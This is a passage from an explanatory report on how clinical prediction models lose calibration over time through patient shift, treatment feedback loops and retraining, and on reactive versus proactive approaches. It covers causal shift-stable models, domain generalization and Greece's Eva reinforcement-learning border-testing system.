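The remedy requires work at each hospital because the groups fit only this database, and a different record system would need new ones. The study also compares AUROCs, so it does not show whether the predicted probabilities stayed accurate.

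### Nine years of kidney injury

The best-known long-term study of calibration is *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), by Davis, Lasko and colleagues. They trained several kinds of model on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 to predict who would develop acute kidney injury during their stay. They then tested the unchanged models on admissions up to 2012.

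According to the summary in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUROC stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same years, the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that correctly predicted an average risk of 7.7% in 2003 and never changed its prediction would have had an O:E ratio of about 0.8 by the end of the period.

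Label shift alone does not explain this, because the veterans were getting older, more of them had diabetes or cancer, and they were taking more medicines, which would normally mean more kidney injury. Kidney injury became less common instead, so the risk for a patient with given data had probably fallen too, perhaps because doctors had become better at preventing it. False alarms gradually increased over the nine years, but a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would not have noticed a problem.

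The same pattern is clearer in heart surgery, where *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives figures for EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after an operation. They cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Average predicted risk | Patients who died | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
| End of the period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.37 |

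Predicted risk rose because surgeons were operating on older or sicker patients, or at least recording more of their illnesses. Deaths fell because surgery had become safer. Together, these changes turned a moderate overestimate into a nearly threefold one, without any emergency such as a pandemic. The final error was about as large as the 4C score's in New Zealand, but it took ten years to develop instead of two.

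A hospital can't count on its choice of algorithm to prevent drift, because the evidence on which algorithms last longest is mixed. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), Davis compared seven methods for predicting kidney injury and death within 30 days. All of them kept their discrimination and lost calibration, but random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regression models. But *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review from November 2025, cites a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope close to 1 on later patients, while models built from decision trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

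### How common is degradation?

*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* found few studies that followed a model for more than 12 months, so evidence about long-term decline is limited. Loss of calibration over one to three years appeared common in the longer studies, but researchers who find a decline may be more likely to publish than those who find none.

Some models degrade little over time. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* describes a score that its developers finalized in 2015 and tested unchanged on four later surveys, up to 2023. The AUROC was stable, and the O:E ratio ranged from 0.83 to 1.02, so at worst the score predicted about 20% more suicide attempts than the adolescents reported. Surveys were probably an easier test than hospital data would be, because their questions can stay the same every time.

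The paper also reviews earlier work on predicting suicide from health records, with mixed findings. Two teams gained little by rebuilding models that had stayed stable. A third found that large changes in diagnosis codes and medical practice did not necessarily ruin a model, while a fourth found serious miscalibration when a model was used live. The paper concludes that it isn't safe to assume a model will either decay or stay stable, which seems right.

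Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as degradation. If a model's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.77, it may be out of date, or this year's patients may be harder to rank. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) separates the two by comparing an old model with a newly trained one on the same year's patients. It defines the ageing effect of a model that is Δ years old as the average, over all available years t, of

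(AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

The measure subtracts 0.5 because guessing would score 0.5. If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the old model has lost 0.03 of a possible 0.30, or 10% of its useful performance. If both score 0.77, the patients have become harder to rank and retraining would not help. The measure ignores calibration, so the kidney injury models could have scored well on it while overestimating risk more every year.

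*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how to detect and correct degradation, cites work in which models that relied on older data did worse than models trained on recent data. It also cites larger studies, including one of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland. That study covers only 2016 to 2018, a short period compared with how long hospitals keep their software.

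### When a successful model looks wrong

Change can also come from the model itself, through a feedback loop in which its output changes care and the changed care alters the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the better a model and the treatment that follows from it work, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

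In a hypothetical case, a model flags 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of death without treatment, and the hospital treats everyone whose risk is at least 30%. Treatment halves the risk, so 20 patients die instead of 40. An analyst sees 40 expected deaths and 20 observed ones, an O:E ratio of 0.5, and concludes that the model overestimates risk by a factor of two.

The analyst then recalibrates the model to give such patients a risk of 20%. This is below the threshold, so the next 100 patients get no treatment, and 40 of them die. Now the model seems to underestimate risk by a factor of two. If the analyst corrects it again, treatment resumes and the cycle repeats, with 20 extra deaths in every round without treatment.

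The AUROC can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the hospital has another 900 patients whom the model does not flag, with a 10% risk of death. Without treatment, the model's AUROC across both groups is 0.62. When doctors treat the flagged patients, it falls to 0.55, because the flagged patients' death rate is now closer to that of the other patients. If treatment lowered their risk to 10%, the AUROC would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

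A new drug or a milder virus that halved everyone's risk would also produce an O:E ratio of 0.5, and the analyst would then be right to recalibrate. The hospital can't distinguish the two situations from outcomes alone, so it also needs to know who received treatment and whether the prediction was the reason.

Lenert and colleagues therefore doubt that refitting a model is always the best response, and want developers to include treatment in the model. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call this approach prediction under intervention. In the invented case, such a model would give each flagged patient two risk estimates, 40% without treatment and 20% with it. The 20 deaths among 100 treated patients would match the second estimate, so nobody would see a reason to recalibrate.

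Such a model is hard to build, though. Doctors usually treat the sickest patients, so in ordinary records treated patients often do worse than untreated ones, even if the treatment works. Developers can correct for this only if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' choices. Data from randomised trials avoid the problem, but most treatments have no trial large enough to train a detailed model.

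### Retraining on altered outcomes

A feedback loop can do more damage when a model is retrained than when it is recalibrated, because retraining can change which measurements the model associates with death. Suppose the model's warning about a patient with failing kidneys and low blood pressure helps doctors save the patient's life. The record now shows that a patient with these signs survived. With enough such records, the retrained model underestimates the danger of these signs.

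Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, simulated this in 2023 with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results of three scenarios:

| What the simulated hospital did | Result |
|---|---|
| Used a mortality model, then retrained it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
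| Used a kidney injury model, then built a mortality model from the resulting records | The mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Lower specificity means more false alarms. The second scenario is the most worrying for hospitals, because the team that builds the mortality model may not know that another model has affected its training data. If doctors prevent deaths by acting on kidney warnings, the link between kidney trouble and death weakens in the records of the patients they treated.

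In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" and recommends that hospitals record which patients the predictions affected. Developers could then leave those patients out of the training data or adjust for their treatment.

These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on the team's assumptions about how often doctors act on a prediction and how well the treatment works. One round of retraining can do serious damage under some assumptions, but the simulation didn't measure how much damage retraining has done in any real hospital.

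### Accurate models that cause harm

A model can also look good while harming patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for people who are dying of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for the patients most likely to live another six months. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is now treating the patients who benefit least.

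In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. After six months, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group are alive, which gives the model an AUROC of 0.60. The hospital then stops treating the fast group, and only 20 of them survive, while survival in the slow group stays the same. The AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more patients have died.

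Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody and the mix of patients stays the same. An earlier version of the paper, which van Amsterdam and colleagues released in 2023, sets out what a change in AUROC means in each case:

| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
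|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the best outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The invented case with 100 flagged patients belongs in the first row, and the radiotherapy case in the last. Someone who assumes that a higher AUROC is better would draw the wrong conclusion in four of the eight combinations.

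The team also ran numerical experiments with a range of treatment effects. Some harmful models had a higher AUROC after deployment, sometimes by more than 0.1, even when the treatment effects were moderate and similar in both groups. Real hospitals are more complicated because doctors treated some patients and not others before the model arrived, and models use many variables. The table is therefore more useful as a warning than as a test for hospitals.

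Rationing can lead to this kind of harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention ventilators in a pandemic, which doctors may keep for the patients most likely to survive. Balcarcel and colleagues work through a similar case with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted chance falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't find out because it no longer uses it on these patients.

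With ECMO, every death confirms the prediction, which makes this loop more dangerous than the one in the 100-patient case. There, withholding treatment causes deaths that contradict the recalibrated model, so the error eventually becomes visible.

The paper's second result is that if a model is well calibrated before deployment and stays so after doctors start using it to decide on treatment, each group of patients must have the same outcomes as before. The model either changed no one's treatment or changed it only for patients whose outcomes the treatment did not affect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for decisions about treatment.

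A model that stays calibrated after deployment can still be useful, because it can show who doesn't need treatment. If NHS England's policy on remdesivir is right about patients with low 4C scores, doctors can stop giving them the drug without changing how many survive, so the score will stay calibrated. The patients avoid the side effects, and the hospital saves the drug for others. But good calibration after deployment is not evidence that a model saves lives.

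### When the loop is weak

A feedback loop needs several things to happen in sequence. Doctors have to see the prediction and do something they would not otherwise have done, and that action has to change the outcome. If doctors follow the model's advice for a share a of the flagged patients, and the treatment cuts their risk by a share r, then a model that was accurate before deployment will have an O:E ratio of

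O:E = 1 − a × r

among those it flags. In the 100-patient case, a was 1 and r was 0.5, which gave 0.5. If doctors follow the advice only one time in ten, the ratio is 0.95, or 38 deaths instead of 40. No hospital could distinguish that from chance in 100 patients. If a model like this has an O:E ratio of 0.5, the feedback loop is not the main reason.

Balcarcel and colleagues therefore want hospitals to measure how often staff act on predictions. If a model seems to overestimate risk and staff often act on its predictions, it may be working well, and withdrawing it could lead to deaths. If staff rarely act on them, the hospital should look for a shift in its patients, treatments or records. The loop also tends to be weaker when the outcome soon follows the prediction, since doctors have less chance to intervene.

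A model can't create a feedback loop if staff never see its predictions. The University of Michigan ran its *C. difficile* model without showing the results to staff, so the model could not have affected its own accuracy. The studies in Munich and Perth applied models to stored records, so the declines they found also had causes outside the models. For the same reason, feedback loops can't explain the growing errors of the kidney injury models that Davis and colleagues tested.

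A loop is harder to rule out for the Epic sepsis model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUROC like the one in the Michigan validation might partly reflect successful treatment. Some of the apparent false alarms could be cases where staff treated an infection early enough to prevent sepsis. Successful treatment can't explain the cases the model missed, because without an alert the model could not have changed anyone's care.

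## What is the difference between reactive and proactive machine learning?

A reactive approach responds to a change after it happens, and a proactive one acts beforehand. In health care, "proactive" has at least three meanings. Luo, Wunderink and Lloyd-Jones, in their *JAMA* viewpoint, use it for a process in which results from using a model guide which data are collected next. Subbaswamy and Saria, computer scientists at Johns Hopkins University, use it for building a model that will keep working after a change, without any data from the place where it will run. The everyday meaning, which pandemic planners usually call preparedness, is having protocols, data agreements and monitoring plans ready before a crisis. A system can be proactive in one of these senses and reactive in another.

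### Letting results steer data collection

*Proactive vs Reactive Machine Learning in Health Care* (2022) calls a process reactive when experts gather data, build a model and deploy it, with information flowing only in that direction. If the patients change, somebody has to notice and make corrections by hand. In a proactive process, results from the deployed model automatically guide the next round of data collection, and the data and the model change together.

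Suppose a hospital's model was trained on data from 2,000 patients over 60 but only ten under 30, and none of those ten died. This is weak evidence that young patients are at low risk, because even if their real death rate were 26%, there would be a 5% chance that all ten would survive. In a reactive process, this gap in the data may last until a doctor complains about the predictions for young patients. A proactive system would identify the gap itself and direct the hospital to test or follow up more young people.

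The viewpoint divides proactive machine learning into two levels. McNemar's news report on the article, *Viewpoint*, gives examples of the levels but doesn't define them. Health care has begun to adopt level 1, and the example appears to be Eva, which Greece used to decide which arriving travellers to test for the virus. One example of level 2 is REMAP, a trial that adjusts patients' chances of getting each treatment as results come in. Another is software that reads what patients write about the lasting effects of COVID-19 and adds it to the data. Judging by these examples, level 1 uses results to choose whom to measure, while level 2 extends this feedback to treatment and data preparation.

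The proposal for proactive machine learning addresses a real weakness, since many of the pandemic's models were built on data from too few patients or the wrong ones. But a hospital can't choose who falls ill, so it can control only the data it decides to collect, such as data from tests, follow-up calls and, in a trial, treatments. Choosing that data better also wouldn't have helped with duplicate images in a test set or with a sepsis model that already missed two thirds of cases before the pandemic.

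The examples also differ from the models that failed. Eva allocated tests and REMAP compares treatments, so neither is a clinical prediction model that doctors use at the bedside. McNemar describes an idea for the patient-written text but reports no results.

A system that influences which data it collects creates a feedback loop by design. If it collects data only where it expects to find something, it can reinforce its own mistakes, like the hospital that stopped offering ECMO to a group of patients and so never learned that their chances had improved. According to the viewpoint, Eva guarded against this by using some tests to find infected travellers ("exploitation") and others to learn about groups with too little data ("exploration"). A hospital would likewise have to test some patients who probably don't need it.

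### Building a model that does not need new data

Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, define the terms differently, calling a method reactive if it corrects a model with data from the place of use. For example, a developer might take patient records from the new hospital, usually without outcomes, and give more weight to the training patients who resemble them. Developers can't do this if they don't yet know where the model will run or what will change. A proactive method uses knowledge of causes and effects to build a shift-stable model, which relies only on relationships that should also hold in the new setting.

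Their main example is a model that screens patients for meningitis, which can make blood pressure drop dangerously. The developer begins with a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

- smoking → meningitis
- smoking → beta blockers (smoking causes heart disease, for which doctors prescribe them)
- beta blockers → blood pressure
- meningitis → blood pressure

The hospital records blood pressure and beta blockers but not smoking. The developer then marks the arrows that could differ between hospitals. Doctors differ in how readily they prescribe beta blockers to smokers, so the arrow from smoking to beta blockers is unstable. The drug's effect on blood pressure is biological and should be the same everywhere.

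Next, the developer traces every route by which an input carries information about meningitis. Beta blockers have two routes, and the first runs through smoking. Patients who take beta blockers are more likely to smoke and therefore more likely to have meningitis, but this route includes the unstable arrow. The second route runs through blood pressure. If a patient has low blood pressure, beta blockers offer a harmless explanation, which makes meningitis less likely. That reasoning is sound in any hospital, but a model that has beta blockers as an input will mix the two routes, so the developer removes the variable.

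Removing beta blockers from the model also makes blood pressure unreliable. A low reading may now mean only that the patient takes the drug, which brings back the link with smoking. The procedure therefore removes blood pressure too, leaving the model with no inputs.

Subbaswamy and Saria avoid this problem by estimating what the patient's blood pressure would have been without the drug. If beta blockers lower it by 15 points on average, a patient who takes them and has a reading of 95 gets an adjusted value of 110. A patient with the same reading who doesn't take them stays at 95 and is more likely to have meningitis. The adjusted value reflects the disease but not the hospital's prescribing habits, so the developer can safely use it in the model.

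This works only if the diagram is right and the hospital records the treatment. Subbaswamy and Saria's version also assumes that the effects of the drug and the disease are additive. If beta blockers lower blood pressure more in patients with meningitis than in others, the adjusted value will be wrong.

### What stability costs

Subbaswamy and Saria tested the method on sepsis, using the records of 27,633 patients from their institution's hospital. Of these, 388 had sepsis with a blood-clotting problem. The models predicted this from a clotting test, age and seven long-term conditions. The ordinary model also used five kinds of treatment that affect clotting.

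The team created the shift artificially. From the training data they randomly discarded 90% of the patients who had received treatment but did not have sepsis, which made a treated patient's odds of sepsis about ten times higher than in reality. The ordinary model could exploit this false clue. The shift-stable model used the clotting result with the estimated effects of treatment, age and the other conditions removed. The team repeated the experiment 100 times, with these average results (the AUPR is more sensitive to false alarms than the AUROC):

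| Test patients | Ordinary model | Shift-stable model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected in the same way as the training patients | AUROC 0.98, AUPR 0.45 | AUROC 0.96, AUPR 0.38 |
| Not selected | AUROC 0.95, AUPR 0.24 | AUROC 0.96, AUPR 0.30 |

The shift-stable model performed worse than the ordinary model on patients like those in the training data and better on other patients. Most developers compare models only on the first kind of patient, so they would have chosen the ordinary model. But the team had created exactly the kind of shift that the method is designed to handle. The experiment shows what the method can do when its builders correctly anticipate the shift, but not how often they do so in real hospitals.

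Large mistakes in the adjustment can also cancel the benefit. In a simulation with two hospitals, the ordinary model's AUROC fell from 0.95 at the first hospital to 0.80 at the second, while the shift-stable model scored 0.96 and 0.97. But when large random errors were added to the adjusted values, the shift-stable model did worse at the second hospital than a model that kept the unstable variables.

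Whether a stable model is the better choice depends on how much the developer thinks conditions might change. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, show mathematically that in simple linear models a stable model has the same average error whatever the conditions. An ordinary model has a smaller error than the stable one when conditions are close to those in training, but a much larger error when they are very different.

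Their test on real data used hourly bicycle rentals, with each season as a separate setting. In the other three seasons, the ordinary model had a lower average squared error than the stable model (51 compared with 58). But its errors varied far more from case to case, over a range of 105 compared with 35.

In medicine, the worst case can matter more than the average. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a well-known model of death from pneumonia, trained on hospital patients, that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying. The hospital tended to send asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care lowered their risk. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, so it would have encouraged doctors to send home some of the patients who most needed hospital care. A model that avoided this error would be better, even if it were slightly less accurate.

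### Shifts that the builders did not foresee

A shift-stable model protects only against the changes its builders marked on the diagram. The method in *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020), for example, learns part of the diagram from data collected in several places. The developer then declares which relationships might change, and the guarantee covers only those.

They see this as an advantage over methods that search for patterns shared by several datasets. Suppose a team trains a pneumonia model on X-rays from hospitals with different scanners but the same rules about which patients to X-ray lying down. The search may find a pattern that still holds when the scanner changes. But the team can't learn from the search that the pattern will fail where the rules differ, because every hospital in the data followed the same rules. With a diagram, the team at least knows which changes it has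 considered.

A deeper limit of shift-stable models is that the proof by Subbaswamy and colleagues holds only if the process producing the outcome stays the same. Dexamethasone changed that process, and leaving out unstable inputs would not have corrected a mortality model for it. Safer heart surgery also changed the process, which left EuroSCORE predicting too many deaths. Better treatment is one of the most common reasons models lose calibration, so shift-stable models leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

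### Can software find the stable patterns by itself?

Drawing a causal diagram takes expert knowledge, so an algorithm that could find the lasting patterns without one would be useful. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested whether algorithms could do this for intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They grouped the patients into four periods from 2008 to 2019 and trained neural networks to predict death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator.

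The team compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all patients, with five methods meant to produce more robust models. One learns an internal summary of each patient that lets the same final formula work best in every period. Three make patients from different periods look alike inside the network, so that it can't rely on details specific to one period. The fifth gives extra weight to the period on which the model does worst. The team trained all the models on data from 2008–2016 and tested them on patients from 2017–2019.

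None of the methods was reliably better than ordinary training on the same years. Some models did slightly better and others slightly worse, with AUROCs differing by at most 0.05. Giving some of the methods up to 1,500 records without outcomes from 2017–2019 made no meaningful difference.

Sepsis had the largest shift. Guo and colleagues illustrate the sepsis results with 100 typical patients from 2017–2019, 11 of whom develop sepsis. The hospital acts on any risk above 10%.

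| Training data | Method | Missed cases, out of 11 | False alarms, out of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | Ordinary | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | Ordinary | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, plus 1,500 records without outcomes from 2017–2019 | Robust (one of the three that make periods look alike) | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019 | Ordinary | 4 | 23 |

Adding data from 2011–2016 improved results more than changing the method did. Some of that gain may come from having a larger number of patients rather than more recent data. Still, the obvious conclusion for a hospital with a limited budget is to spend it on up-to-date data before trying a more sophisticated algorithm.

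None of the five methods used a causal diagram, so the study is not direct evidence against them. Guo and colleagues suggest trying causal diagrams in future work. Their results fit with the earlier experiment at the same Boston hospital, in which grouping the record codes by clinical meaning prevented most of the damage from new software. The researchers in that experiment knew what had changed, while the five methods had to work without that knowledge.

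Later research is more mixed. *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites a study in which methods of this general kind helped predict readmission of diabetic patients across hospitals. It also cites evidence that foundation models, large networks trained on many unlabelled records and then adapted to a particular prediction, hold up better over time. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* explores that approach.

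### The causal approach in 2026

In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) want developers to decide what to predict and where, diagram the causes and likely shifts, check what data and resources they have, and only then choose a technique. They don't offer a single method for making models robust, and they doubt that a universal one exists.

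The diagram matters because changes that look the same in the data can need different remedies. In a hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital where the measurements look different. The developers assume the patients differ and reweight the training data. This doesn't help because the difference comes from the second hospital's monitoring equipment, so they need to calibrate the measurements instead.

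In another of their examples, a model predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. It uses a biological marker of Alzheimer's disease and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the disease's symptoms. A model trained in a clinic that prescribes donepezil only for advanced symptoms will treat the drug as a sign that severe dementia is near, and will raise false alarms in a clinic that prescribes it early. Since prescribing varies between clinics and the marker's link to dementia should not, the safest model uses the marker alone.

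Butler and colleagues would still let the developer keep the drug in the model for the extra accuracy if tests show that prescribing differences would do little damage. A developer who already has data from the second clinic may be able to adjust for that clinic's habits, which Subbaswamy and Saria would class as a reactive correction. Stability is therefore one option among several in the framework, and I-SPEC likewise advises guarding only against the shifts most likely to cause trouble.

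The drawback of proactive learning, as Butler and colleagues describe it, is that developers must specify the shifts they expect. They admit that causal diagrams are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in staffing, workflow or professional habits may be hard to draw. Their three case studies illustrate the framework but do not measure how much it improves a model. One of their own examples also shows how hard shifts are to predict. Until April 2020 the standard international system had no diagnosis code for COVID-19, so hospitals recorded patients under pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A careful developer in 2019 might have noted on a diagram that diagnosis codes can change, but could hardly have known which codes would become unreliable.

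### Preparing before a crisis

Researchers can prepare for change without predicting exactly what will change. ISARIC, an international consortium that studies severe new infections, had a clinical protocol ready years before 2020. It sets out which patients to include and what to record for any dangerous new infection, so researchers could use it for COVID-19, which did not exist when it was written. The British version had ethical approval in England from 2013. Its records of COVID-19 patients begin on 6 February 2020, within a week of the country's first confirmed cases, and supplied the data for the 4C Mortality Score.

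*Machine learning to assist clinical decision-making during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a demand for "Emergency ML", for which researchers compressed the usual sequence of tests on stored records, live tests and gradual launch. A team can save time without skipping the tests if the protocol, approvals and data-sharing agreements already exist.

It is uncertain how much the protocol contributed to the 4C score's success, because Britain also had a national health service and a large research network, and a team in Birmingham built a similarly accurate model from about a thousand patients. A protocol supplies data quickly but doesn't keep a model accurate afterwards, as the 4C score's later overestimates in New Zealand show.

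Readiness also helped products reach patients. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for pandemic preparedness and response* found that early in the pandemic, most new tools were still at the research stage, while developers adapted some existing products for use. In the earlier count, likewise, about half of the 66 applications used in patient care predated COVID-19. But a ready product can still be unproven, as the Epic Deterioration Index was when doctors began using it on COVID-19 patients.

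A monitoring plan is therefore as much a part of preparation as the model. The University of Michigan already had a committee that could switch off its sepsis alerts, and the committee did so within weeks of the first COVID-19 patient. A hospital without such a committee would first have had to work out who could make that decision.

*Northwestern University resource and education development initiatives to advance collaborative artificial intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Luo, Mao and colleagues, still lists the move from reactive to proactive AI as a gap to fill. Its many authors include all three who wrote the viewpoint. Much of the work it describes is preparation. For example, software extracts commonly needed facts from doctors' notes before anyone requests them and stores them in a format that the university's hospitals share. This makes the next model quicker to build, but it does not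 by itself create a loop in which a model's results determine what data to collect.

### Proactive in one sense, reactive in another

The three meanings overlap so little that the same system can get opposite labels:

| System | Results steer data collection | Built to be stable without data from the place of use | Prepared before the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Yes | No | No |
| REMAP | Yes | No | Yes, as a pneumonia trial |
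| 4C Mortality Score | No | No | Yes, through the ISARIC protocol |
| Subbaswamy and Saria's sepsis model | No | Yes | No |
| A model retrained every year under a plan made in advance | No | No | Yes |

The first two columns can conflict. Eva depended on a constant supply of new results from the place where it ran, which makes it reactive by Subbaswamy and Saria's definition. Their own sepsis model is fixed once training ends, so by the viewpoint's standard it belongs to the old one-way process. Guo and colleagues make the distinction less clear by presenting all their robust methods as possible ways to deal with change "proactively", including those that use records from the later period.

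The approaches are useful at different times. On the first day of an epidemic, a hospital has no local outcomes, so it can rely only on preparation and on relationships it expects to hold. Within a few weeks it has results from its own patients, and it would be a mistake to ignore them to keep a model stable, especially if treatment is improving. The hospital can then also steer data collection, if outcomes arrive quickly and it has a real choice about whom to test, follow up or treat.

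## How did systems that kept learning during the pandemic work?

Two of the viewpoint's examples of proactive machine learning ran on a large scale in 2020. Eva used recent test results to choose which travellers Greece tested next, and in peak season it found an estimated 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have. REMAP-CAP, a trial of pneumonia treatments, used patients' outcomes to decide which treatments to keep offering, and found two drugs that help critically ill COVID-19 patients survive. Both systems could act on their own results, which few hospital prediction models can do.

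### Choosing whom to test at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020 Greece reopened to tourists but could test only about one arriving household in six. The government first planned to pick travellers at random, but instead it used Eva, a reinforcement learning system, at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. Reinforcement learning systems learn which actions work from the results of their earlier actions. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe Eva's daily loop in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*.

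At least 24 hours before arrival, one member of each household filled in a form with the country and region they were coming from, their age group and their gender. Households submitted about 42,000 forms a day in August and September.

The software then sorted travellers into types. Combining every region, age group and gender would have given more than 500,000 types, most with hardly any travellers, so the team started with one type per country. Once a week it ran a LASSO regression on the last 14 days of test results. This method penalises weights so strongly that most become exactly zero. A region that kept a positive weight became a separate type, because its travellers were testing positive more often than their country's average suggested. Spain, for example, could split into Madrid and the rest of Spain. Age and gender never kept a weight, probably because one person filled in the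 form for a whole family.

Next came an estimate of prevalence, the share of each type who were infected. Only about 2 in 1,000 tests were positive, so the raw share of positives was very erratic. On 1 September it was further from the truth, on average, than a guess of zero for every country. The team used empirical Bayes, which pulls each type's estimate towards the average of similar types:

estimated prevalence = (α + positives) / (α + β + tests)

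The numbers α and β act like counts of earlier positive and negative tests. The team calculated them from the results of all countries under the same travel rules. If α were 1 and β were 499, for example, each type would start as if it had already had one positive in 500 tests.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives and tests in the last 14 days | 8 in 2,000 | 0 in 20 |
| Raw share of positives | 0.40% | 0% |
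| Estimated prevalence | 9/2,500 = 0.36% | 1/520 = 0.19% |
| Upper 95% bound | 0.58% | 0.58% |

Type A's estimate depends mostly on its own results, and type B's almost entirely on the average. The upper bound, which the true prevalence has a 5% chance of exceeding, is about the same for both types. A rule based only on the estimates would send every test to type A as long as enough type A travellers were arriving. Border staff would then have no new results for type B and would not know if infections in that group rose tenfold.

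*Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a second paper by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, explains why the team did not use a more powerful method. The team trained a gradient boosted model, which combines many decision trees, on two weeks of results and then added a single invented positive case from one country. Estimates for other countries changed by between −81% and +504%. Officials were using the estimates to set travel rules, so they could not accept changes that nobody could explain.

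### Exploration and exploitation

Computer scientists call the problem of balancing finding infections now (exploitation) against learning about little-tested types (exploration) a multi-armed bandit. The name refers to a gambler who has to work out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them.

Eva balanced them with a risk score called the optimistic Gittins index. Suppose the next test could go either to a traveller of a given type or to one from a group whose prevalence, λ, is known exactly. The type's index is the value of λ at which the two choices are equally good, if a day of testing would reveal the type's true prevalence, r:

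λ = (1 − γ) × E(r) + γ × E(max(r, λ))

E is the average over the possible values of r, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future days count. The last term raises the index when r is uncertain, because testing can continue with this type if r turns out to be higher than λ and switch to the known group if it is lower. With γ at 0.9, type A's index is about 0.48% and type B's is about 0.40%, even though type B's estimated prevalence is only about half of type A's.

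To make the software explore more than its formula alone would have, the team also had it multiply α, β and the recent counts each day by a factor usually between 0.1 and 0.5, which made every estimate less certain. The team adjusted this factor so that every type with enough travellers got at least 500 tests in 14 days, roughly the number needed to distinguish a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. Type B, with 20 tests, would have been due for many more.

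Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, and the software had to plan each day's tests in advance. If it had updated the index only when results arrived, the same type of traveller would have ranked highest all day and received thousands of tests. So after assigning each test, the software added the expected result (a small fraction of a positive and the rest of a negative) to that type's record. This left the estimate unchanged but made it more certain, so the index fell and the software could choose other types. The team compared the two versions on data from 1 September. Without the adjustment, the software would have tested more than half the travellers from a country with 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. With it, the software tested nearly everyone from the second country and very few from the first.

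Staff swabbed the selected travellers, who isolated themselves until the result came back. The new results then went into the next estimates.

From late August, about 40% of the tests went to travellers whom a purely exploitative rule would have skipped. Many of these travellers came from types with medium prevalence, so exploration lowered the estimated prevalence among the people tested only moderately, by about 20% on average.

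*Reconciling Risk Allocation and Prevalence Estimation in Public Health Using Batched Bandits* (Chugg and Ho, 2021) used simulated outbreaks to test whether exploration is worth this drawback. A rule that sent 99% of tests to the area with the highest known infection rate usually did worse than random testing, because it missed new outbreaks elsewhere. Methods that explored more did better than random testing. The simulations assume that testing an area slows the spread there, which is reasonable if infected people isolate.

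### How many more infections did Eva find?

Greece did not run any other testing policy alongside Eva, so the team estimated what other policies would have found. It considered random testing and three policies that would have tested travellers in proportion to their home country's cases per person, deaths per person or share of positive tests. The table shows the ratio of infections Eva found to infections each of these policies would have found.

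| Alternative policy | August–September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Cases per person | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Deaths per person | 1.37 | 1.13 |
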